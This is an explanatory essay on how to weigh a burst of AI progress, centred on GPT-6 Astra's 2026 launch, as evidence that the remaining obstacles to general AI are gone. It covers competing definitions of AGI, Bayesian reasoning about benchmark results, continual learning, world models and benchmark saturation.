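# How to judge whether a burst of AI progress removes the remaining obstacles to general AI

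## The question, and what would count as an answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, means an AI system able to do or learn the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Several of the largest AI companies say they are pursuing it. Arguments about how near it is are usually about obstacles, meaning abilities or properties that general AI needs, current systems lack, and current methods may not provide. Since late 2024, AI systems have improved so quickly that with each new jump people ask again whether any obstacles remain.

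The question came up again on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Brockman believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). OpenAI made no official declaration. A year earlier, such a declaration would have had legal weight. An October 2025 agreement tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI and required an expert panel to verify any claim that it had arrived, according to Deni Ellis Béchard's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* in Scientific American. By the time Astra was released, those rights no longer depended on AGI, as *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) noted, and Brockman described AGI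 as more of a mission or spiritual concept.

Others denied that Astra's scores showed any such thing. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, on which Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7% with the standard kind. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called the result a major milestone and added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there would surely be trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the same publication that a high score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) establishes strong performance on that benchmark, but cannot by itself establish that a system has crossed into a different category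 of intelligence.

### Reasoning models

Astra is a reasoning model, which is a language model that has learned through reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Training for these models has two stages, and the difference between them affects how much weight a high score deserves.

In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every token, which is a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that did come next. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. Nothing at this stage checks whether the text is correct, but the model still learns a lot. In *AI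 labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviews Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who points out that predicting the next word demands considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

In reinforcement learning, the model gets a problem with a known answer, such as a competition mathematics question, and writes many attempts at it. A program marks the final answers. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average score is 0.25. In one common version of the method, the training program raises the probability of the words in each correct attempt with a weight of 0.75, the difference between its score and the average, and lowers the probability of the words in each wrong attempt with a weight of 0.25. Nobody has to show the model examples of good reasoning. Habits such as rechecking a step or abandoning a dead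 end become more common because attempts that contain them succeed more often.

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, that December. The two models began the present burst of progress, and other companies soon had their own. Astra still relies on both stages. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to large-scale pretraining together with reinforcement learning on increasingly long tasks.

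Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a computer can easily mark right or wrong, such as proofs, programs with tests and games with a clear win. Benchmark designers favour these tasks for the same reason. So a company that trains its models intensively will tend to improve the abilities that are easiest to test, whether or not the other abilities keep up.

### Three definitions of general AI

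People who argue about whether an obstacle remains often mean different things by "general AI". Most current definitions are based on breadth, economic value or learning.

The breadth definition concerns the range of human cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a paper by 33 authors including Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio, requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It follows a standard psychological model of human abilities and divides cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. It leaves out physical skills and does not try to measure economic value. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57% of the human level. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, it came near the human level on knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics but fell far below it on speed, memory, vision and hearing.

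The economic definition comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd takes this to mean that employers would prefer to hire the AI for almost any job, which is arguably stricter than the charter's "most". Johnson objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and institutions. If so, a change in the labour market could change what qualifies as AGI, even if no AI system changed.

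The learning definition goes back to François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes his 2019 formulation, which equates intelligence with how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knows, how much experience it has had, and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. A chess program that beats every human after millions of practice games shows little intelligence by this definition. ARC Prize would count a system as AGI if it could acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

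The significance of Astra's launch results depends on which of these definitions is used. The ARC-AGI-3 score matters most on the learning definition, since the test counts the moves a player needs to work out and finish an unfamiliar game. On the breadth definition, the score is mainly evidence about reasoning, one of ten domains, and reveals little about long-term memory, where earlier models did badly. On the economic definition, it barely matters. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives two less celebrated figures that are more relevant to that definition: 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multistep business workflows across several applications. OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison, but 41.4% is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most paid work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*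 reports that Astra also ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of tasks from 44 occupations by the firm Artificial Analysis.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried this exercise more formally, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The paper tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the psychometric (ten-domain) and learning definitions, and was undecided under the economic definition for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts deserve some caution, but the argument that these definitions measure different quantities, rather than giving rival estimates of one, does not depend on them.

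There are also people at both extremes, whose answers don't depend on the next benchmark. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, holds that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people.

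Under any of these definitions, we must also decide whether "the system" includes the harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* distinguishes the assembled system that scored 99.9% from the model OpenAI sells, but grants that any developer can use the same features. Bauschard replies that people also think with notebooks and calculators. It seems fair to count a harness that works for any task and discount one built for the test. OpenAI says its settings did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

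### Fast progress, a fallen obstacle, no obstacles left

Even people who share a definition can talk past each other, because "the AGI era" can stand for several claims that need different evidence.

Changes in scores over time can support the claim that progress is fast, because that claim is about rates. On AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% and Astra scored 41.4%. That is very fast progress, even though Astra's score is still below 50%.

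A narrower claim is that a specific obstacle has fallen, which requires someone to have named that obstacle beforehand. ARC-AGI-3 provides an unusually clear example. Before its launch, ARC Prize's staff expected that AI systems might solve the games but would need many more moves than people do, and that this difference would persist. Astra, with OpenAI's harness, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, so the gap has closed in that setting. The result may not carry over to other settings, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize itself warns that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

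The claim that no obstacle is left is much larger, because it covers every necessary ability, including any that nobody has thought to list. Suppose that general AI needs ten abilities and that each has a 90% chance of being in place. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them are in place is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An unlisted eleventh ability would lower it further. Todd suspects that some unlisted abilities exist, and guesses that even a perfect score across the ten domains would not be enough, because some missing abilities are hard to benchmark.

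An optimist should question the assumption that the ten abilities are independent. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to a much broader capacity. If the ten abilities have a common source of this kind, they will tend to arrive together, and the chance of having all ten could be close to 90%. Much of the disagreement about AGI is between people who expect this, and so treat one striking success as evidence about the other abilities, and people who expect abilities to arrive separately and want to see each one.

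### How much a result should change one's mind

To weigh a test result as evidence about a single named obstacle, we can compare how probable the result is if the obstacle is gone with how probable it is if the obstacle remains. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the obstacle is gone, given the result, equal the odds before the result multiplied by this ratio.

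Suppose someone is 20% confident that an obstacle is gone. A system would pass a certain test 90% of the time if the obstacle is gone and 30% of the time if it remains, perhaps because shortcuts exist. In 100 such situations, the obstacle is gone in 20, and the system passes in 18 of those. The obstacle remains in the other 80, and the system passes in 24 of those. The obstacle is gone in 18 of the 42 passes, so a pass should raise confidence from 20% to about 43%. Equivalently, a pass is three times as likely if the obstacle is gone, so it triples the odds from 1:4 to 3:4.

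Now suppose the developer trained the system on thousands of problems similar to those in the test, and that this raises its chance of passing while the obstacle remains from 30% to 80%. The system still passes in 18 of the 20 situations where the obstacle is gone, but it also passes in 64 of the 80 where it remains. The ratio of the two pass rates drops to 1.125, and confidence that the obstacle is gone rises only to about 22%, even though the published score could be the same as in the first case.

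A failure is also evidence, and often stronger evidence than a pass. With the original numbers, a failure would cut confidence from 20% to about 3%, and even with training aimed at the test, it would cut confidence to 11%. The probability of passing when the obstacle is gone also needs some thought, because a poor harness can make a capable system fail.

All these numbers are invented, and in practice the hard one to estimate is the chance of passing with the obstacle still in place. That chance may be low for people taking a familiar exam, but a machine that does well on a test such as the bar exam may be unable to do what a person with a similar score could do, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in Scientific American's article on the finish line. Repeating a test with new material can help estimate the chance. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which measures whether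 a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, because it was concerned that the models might have already seen the older flaws. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on a version with flaws from the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop. But the increase from Sol's 5.5% to Astra's 39% on the newer flaws is better evidence of new ability than the increase from 78.5% to 100% on the original test.

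Several results can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Two independent passes with a ratio of 3 each would raise the 20% to about 69%, but if both rely on the same shortcut, the second adds little evidence. People who agree about the ratio can still reach very different probabilities. After one such pass, someone who began at 5% should move to about 14%, and someone who began at 50% should move to 75%.

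The method also helps sceptics answer an old complaint. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the old definition. Sometimes they do, and the complaint is fair against anyone who decides that a test was easy only after a machine passes it. Sceptics can avoid this by committing to both probabilities before the result comes in. ARC Prize did something close to this when it launched ARC-AGI-3, by stating that a saturated benchmark (one on which the best systems score near the ceiling) would not be proof of AGI.

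## Theories of what is still missing

ARC Prize could commit itself before the ARC-AGI-3 results came in because it had a particular ability in mind. To say whether anything still separates AI from general intelligence, we need a theory of what general intelligence requires. Some theorists list human abilities and check which ones AI has. Others pick a job that AI keeps doing badly and ask why. Still others look at how AI systems learn and ask what they could never learn that way. Each approach can go wrong. A list may include abilities a machine doesn't need, AI may do a job badly because the software around the model is poor, and people who reason from the learning method may underestimate how much a crude method can achieve with enough computing power.

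### Ten abilities from human psychology

The most detailed inventory is in *A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks and his co-authors based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century using factor analysis, which involves giving many people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating a list of digits also tend to be good at reordering one, but vocabulary scores follow less closely, that suggests the two digit tests measure a distinct ability, in this case working memory. The theory has general intelligence at the top, a layer of broad abilities beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow it. One standard version has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*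 (2026). Hendrycks and his co-authors dropped six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch, and built their ten abilities from the rest.

Each ability is worth 10 points, so a perfect total is 100.

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from single letters to long documents | 6 | 10 |
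| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new facts, stories and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing known facts fluently, without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
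| Hearing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, arithmetic, reaction times | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, and 17 of them came from reasoning, hearing and vision, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Retrieval and speed did not improve. Both models scored zero on memory storage, which was tested with tasks such as retelling a story after a delay or continuing to apply a user's correction without a reminder.

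Evaluators work from descriptions of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, choose the best tests available and grade the results themselves. That makes it harder for a company to train its model on the test, but two evaluators can reach different totals. Aguilera Briones points out that although the ten domains rest on an established theory, the weights, the method of combining scores and the conditions of the memory tests are discretionary. The memory conditions seem especially important because an assistant that can look up notes from earlier sessions might pass some storage tests that the model alone fails.

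The scores are also old, so 57% is not an estimate of where AI stands now. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed GPT-4 and GPT-5 as its examples, and GPT-5 came out about a year before Astra.

A deeper problem is that the list of abilities comes from studies of people, whose broad abilities tend to go together. A person with full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage would be very unusual, yet GPT-5 had that combination. The list is therefore useful for finding differences between AI systems and people, but it can't show that a machine has to eliminate all of them to be generally intelligent.

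### Why the average misleads

Suppose an AI system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on long-term memory storage. Its average is 90%, but it may still be unable to do most jobs. If 70 of every 100 jobs (an invented figure) require workers to remember next month what they learned this month, the system can do at most 30 of the 100, however good it is at everything else. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al.) also warns that a high total can hide a serious gap. It compares such a system to a person with amnesia and recommends publishing the ten scores along with the total.

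Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to make the total reflect the warning. He uses the generalised mean of scores s₁ to sₙ, ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p), which gives low scores more weight as p falls. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores, and as p goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% on his ordinary average, one point above the published total, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

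A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. The result depends heavily on that choice. Nine perfect scores and one zero have a geometric mean of 25% with this floor but 63% with a floor of 1%, and no memory test could tell a score of 1% from a score of one millionth. So I would not treat the 24% as a better measurement than the 57%.

His exercise does show how much the total depends on whether high scores can offset low ones. The lowest scores are the place to look for obstacles.

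In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, and Laura Hiscott sorted GPT-5's remaining gaps by how hard they looked to close. They expected ordinary engineering to close nearly all of them. On part of a spatial reasoning benchmark, for example, OpenAI's models had improved from 43.8% to 70.8% in 15 months, against a human average of 88.9%. The exception was long-term memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models.

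### Continual learning

Researchers usually discuss that gap as the problem of continual learning, which means gaining lasting skills and knowledge from experience after training without losing old ones. It is probably the obstacle people cite most often.

The technical difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, a neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so new training can overwrite old knowledge. Researchers first saw this effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large language models.

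A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how learning a new answer can spoil an old one. Both weights start at 1. The model answers question P by computing a + b, which gives the right answer, 2. We then train it only on question Q, which it answers with a alone and whose right answer is 3. Training moves a from 1 to 3 and leaves b at 1. The model now gets Q right, but its answer to P has become 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have answered both questions correctly, but training on Q alone never changes b. Mixing old questions in with the new ones solves the problem, but a large model then has to go back over a lot of old material for each new lesson.

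AI companies freeze a model's weights when they release it, partly for safety, since users could otherwise teach a public model to behave badly.

Developers have several substitutes. A harness can save notes and show them to the model later. Developers can enlarge the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. They can also use low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen ones. Transformer reports that this works for small updates but not for large changes of skill.

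Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued that notes and long contexts are not enough. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated their work 5 out of 10. The models often improved within a session after he rewrote a few of their paragraphs, but they lost the improvement when the session ended. He compared using notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions. No student would learn to play that way, because much of the skill can't be put into words. Summaries can also omit important details. A coding assistant would sometimes undo an optimisation it had worked out with him, because the summary left out the reason for it.

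Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that AI learning differs from human learning in degree. In his view, people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning could do the same. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He also thought that fairly simple extra training would fix the podcast tasks, and that something other than learning on the job was limiting the models on most useful tasks. If Greenblatt is right, continual learning is more an ability that has already been improving gradually than a separate obstacle.

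Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given two different replies. In August 2025 he said that the problem may be easier than it looks. In February 2026 he told Patel that AI may not need to solve it. Training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and the context window lets it pick up the particulars of a job. Amodei thought these two together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he also said that AI was not yet basically at AGI. His example was programming, where a model can read a whole codebase that a new employee would need six months to understand.

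Patel answered that programming is unusual because the codebase already records most of what a programmer needs to know. This seems right, and few other jobs leave such a complete record. Context length is also a difficulty for Amodei's position. He estimated that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. If it takes one week, six months on the job would amount to about 26 million tokens, far more than the windows of one or two million that Transformer describes. Amodei may be right that longer contexts are an engineering problem, but a longer window still holds only what someone has recorded.

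In late 2026, deployed models still do not learn this way. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports that companies have to guide their reasoning models repeatedly, as they would new employees. The start-up it describes sells a remedy and so has a reason to emphasize the problem, but its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, plays down the difficulty and attributes it mainly to how companies design and deploy the systems. In April, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also listed continual learning among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

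Research has moved further than products. DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* describes a Google method in which a model alternates between waking and sleep. While awake, the model keeps new information in short-term memory. During sleep it takes no new input, and a training process moves the information into newly added weights, which leaves the old weights unchanged. In the toy model, this would be like adding a third weight for question Q. Google's model then practises on material it has generated.

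Another approach is to let a model edit its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere gave a model its weights, some graded practice problems and a programming workspace. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Continual learning mostly means building on earlier gains, and the model did not do this because every session started again from the original weights. But Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and he has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning.

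A convincing demonstration would follow one system through months of varied work and show that it kept improving without losing any old skills. If a system could do this with frozen weights and a good enough notebook, the obstacle would still be gone.

### World models, planning and learning from few examples

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models have a more basic problem than memory. He argues that scaling them up will not produce human-level AI because they lack a good world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess the movement of every leaf on a tree. JEPA compresses the scene into a more abstract description that omits such details, then predicts how the description will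 change. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a robot using one version of JEPA followed commands to move objects it had never seen.

An agent with a world model can plan by trying out actions in the model before taking them. For long projects, it also needs hierarchical planning, which means breaking a goal, such as entering a new market, into steps and those steps into smaller ones. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, is working on models for this purpose. Transformer notes that planning with world models so far works only for fairly short and specific tasks. This approach has therefore not yet shown the generality that LeCun says language models lack.

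Some direct evidence supports his diagnosis. IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta, tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, and Khoja and Hiscott reported in 2025 that the best models did only slightly better than chance. Weak visual perception could explain part of that result. On a visual IQ test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the same puzzles as text. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 also counts against the stronger versions of LeCun's view. It is hard to see how a system could finish unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person without some model of what its moves do. Those games are much simpler than a kitchen or a company, so whether such systems can model the real world remains an open question.

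Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, emphasises learning from few examples. He told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are a more extreme version of the first.

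One explanation for the human advantage is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. Teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours, but they start with a visual system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Since people learn those quickly too, he concludes that they have a better way of learning, and that some principle of machine learning is still missing. He says he has ideas about what it is but can't discuss them.

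The argument has a gap, because evolution could still have helped people learn mathematics. Mathematics is recent, but people may learn it using much older abilities, such as language and spatial reasoning. There is also evidence that current models are inefficient partly by choice. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the AI researcher Abram Demski cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. With some design changes and more passes over the data, their models matched GPT-2, a 2019 model. GPT-2 was weak, but companies with almost unlimited text had little reason to develop models that could learn from less.

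This obstacle overlaps with continual learning. A model that could learn a lesson from three corrections would be far easier to teach on the job than one that needed three thousand. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills covers much of both.

### The case that little or nothing is missing

A group at the University of California, San Diego, holds that general intelligence is already here. Their case is stronger than it may sound, because we ask much less of people than of AI. Nobody is an expert in everything, and few would say that a person with severe amnesia, who can't store new memories, had lost general intelligence. Sutskever makes a similar point for a different purpose when he tells Patel that a human is not an AGI, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and has to learn on the job.

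Part of this dispute is about how to define AGI. Someone who thinks AGI has arrived can agree with Patel that no current model could replace his video editor. A scale with several levels makes this position easier to express. Todd describes one from Google DeepMind, on which current systems count as "emerging" but not yet "competent" AGI. If AGI has to be able to learn whatever people can, a system that forgets what it learned each day doesn't qualify unless its notes make up for the loss.

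Other claims that AGI has arrived are harder to assess. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days after Astra's release without defining the term, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

A more substantial disagreement comes from people who accept that something is missing but expect current methods to supply it. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in the publication Transformer, thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning without a special breakthrough. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

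In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Demski expects AI companies to do more than scale up their current methods, because they have twice changed methods when the old one was running short. A model that only imitates text can do no better than the text that people can supply. Training on human ratings raised that limit, because people can recognise better answers than they can write. Reasoning models raised it again, because a program can check an answer that no person could have produced. Benson-Tilsen replies that Demski is generalising from a few successes, and asks what justifies extending the pattern to truly novel work. They also discussed Demski's finding that models asked to prove a new theorem would produce plausible proofs with a basic error hidden in them. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had left open.

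### "I can see no remaining obstacle"

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen criticised an argument that some people make after a burst of progress. They reason that AGI could arrive at any time because the earlier obstacles have been dealt with and they can't see any others. He compares this to building a bridge, where somebody has to design a structure that holds weight, and it isn't enough that nothing blocks it from doing so. Someone who can't think of an obstacle to AGI may still not know how to build it.

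Benson-Tilsen grants some exceptions. Animal breeders succeed without understanding genetics, because the animals already contain the machinery that makes selection work. An engineer who has built many similar devices can assume that the next one will work unless something looks wrong. He thinks AGI is unlike both cases, because nobody has built one. But training a language model looks much more like breeding than like bridge building. Developers choose the data and the goal, and abilities appear that nobody designed. Benson-Tilsen accepts that many abilities arise this way, but doubts that the process will produce a system that keeps gaining new ones without limit.

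He also warns about the claim that "we just need X". For example, X might be self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go this way, but children's play is far richer, and success with one kind of play does not give us the other. The same caution applies to continual learning. The Google and Illinois methods are both forms of it, but neither is yet the kind of learning an employee does in the first six months of a job.

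Failing to see an obstacle is some evidence that there isn't one. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely we were to notice the obstacle if it existed. Suppose we start 50% confident that an unlisted obstacle exists. If researchers had a 60% chance of noticing such an obstacle, not noticing one should reduce our confidence to about 29%. If they had only a 20% chance, it should fall only to about 44%. Obstacles that show up after months of use are especially easy to miss in the weeks after a launch.

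Demski answers worries about unlisted obstacles by arguing that researchers can deal with them one at a time, trying another method if one fails. He adds that AI could speed up AI research before it has every ability, which would help to remove whatever obstacles are left. These are good reasons to doubt that an unknown obstacle would last long, but they don't show that none exists today.

### Putting the obstacles together

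A future system might do so well that we think each of the four obstacles discussed above (continual learning, world models, hierarchical planning and learning from few examples) is gone with probability 0.8. If we are also 90% confident that the list is complete, and these judgements are independent, the probability that nothing is missing is 0.8⁴ × 0.9, or about 0.37.

The same calculation shows a mistake that sceptics can make. If a good test shows that one of the four obstacles is definitely gone, its 0.8 becomes 1 and the overall probability rises to 0.46. If a sceptic responds by adding a new obstacle, also at 0.8, the overall probability falls back to 0.37. A sceptic who did this after every success could stay at 0.37 whatever AI systems achieved.

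Forrester accuses the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus of something like this. Marcus co-authored the ten-ability definition but has since emphasised ten other requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester thinks are closer to superintelligence. Adding an obstacle is reasonable when a new failure has revealed it, though each such discovery also suggests that earlier lists were less complete than people thought. It is less reasonable when the only new information is a success. Researchers had been studying catastrophic forgetting for decades before the present burst, so continual learning, at least, is not a late addition.

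The figure of 0.37 also assumes that the four obstacles are independent, which is doubtful. If either all four were gone or all four remained, the probability that nothing was missing would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A middle case is more realistic. For example, there might be a 0.7 probability that general improvements in AI carry over to all four obstacles. Each obstacle would then have a 0.95 probability of being gone, compared with 0.45 if the improvements didn't carry over. Overall, each obstacle would still have a 0.8 probability of being gone, but the probability that nothing was missing would be about 0.52.

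Some evidence supports a common cause of this kind. *A Definition of AGI* cites studies in which many AI abilities improved together as the computing power used in pretraining increased. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to improve even the understanding of physics, where models performed close to chance. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, argued in a reply to Patel that once AI can do most programming, it will speed up research on every remaining problem, including continual learning.

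A common cause also makes a failure on one obstacle more informative about the others. In the middle case, if we learn that continual learning is still missing, the chance that general improvements carry over to all four obstacles falls from 70% to about 18%. The chance that any given one of the other three is gone falls from 80% to about 54%.

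## What a saturated benchmark shows

Much of the evidence that AI abilities improve together comes from benchmarks, and the leading models now score too high on many of them to improve much further. How a model reached such a score determines what we can infer from it about an obstacle.

### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are so close together that chance could explain the gaps, and are also near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. For example, the top models might all be stuck at 40%, and a better training method could separate them again. People often use "saturated" differently, for a benchmark on which a model has matched human experts or passed some round number.

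Chance matters because a test is a sample of the questions it could have included. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(s(1 − s)/n). On 500 questions, that is about 0.9 percentage points for a score of 96% and 0.8 for a score of 97%. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two standard errors, or about 1.2 points. By the usual 95% standard, the gap would have to be about 2.3 points before we could rule out chance, but it is only 1 point, or five questions. We would need about 2,600 questions to establish a gap that small. Comparing the models question by question can help, but not enough here. Even if the higher-scoring model got everything right that the other did, plus five more, chance would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time.

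Akhtar and colleagues turn this reasoning into an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models divided by the gap's standard error. The index is 1 if the models are tied and close to 0 if they are far apart. They calculate the standard error with √n in place of n, the number of questions, because some of their benchmarks have a few dozen questions and others have hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Using √500, or about 22, makes the standard error of the gap 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

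They applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from AI developers' own reports and from highly cited papers. Of these, 29 scored at least 0.7, which they call high saturation, and 14 scored at least 0.9. These counts depend heavily on the use of √n instead of the real number of questions. With the real number, the index for MATH-500 would be 0.14, although a gap of 1 point would still be within the noise. Across all 60 benchmarks, switching to the real number kept the ranking much the same but moved 82% of benchmarks into a different one of the five bands. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a high value could mean that progress has stalled rather than that the benchmark is saturated. LiveBench, which its creators update regularly, had an index of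 0.99 even though the leading models scored only about 79%.

The same study looked for design features that delay saturation, and several popular safeguards made no clear difference. Tests with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but only 4 of the 60 were private, too few to settle the matter. Open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice, and avoiding template-generated questions didn't help either. Multilingual tests seemed to last longer, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Larger tests were also less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error in the saturation formula. Of the tests more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but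 age was one of the two most consistent predictors in an analysis of all the features together.

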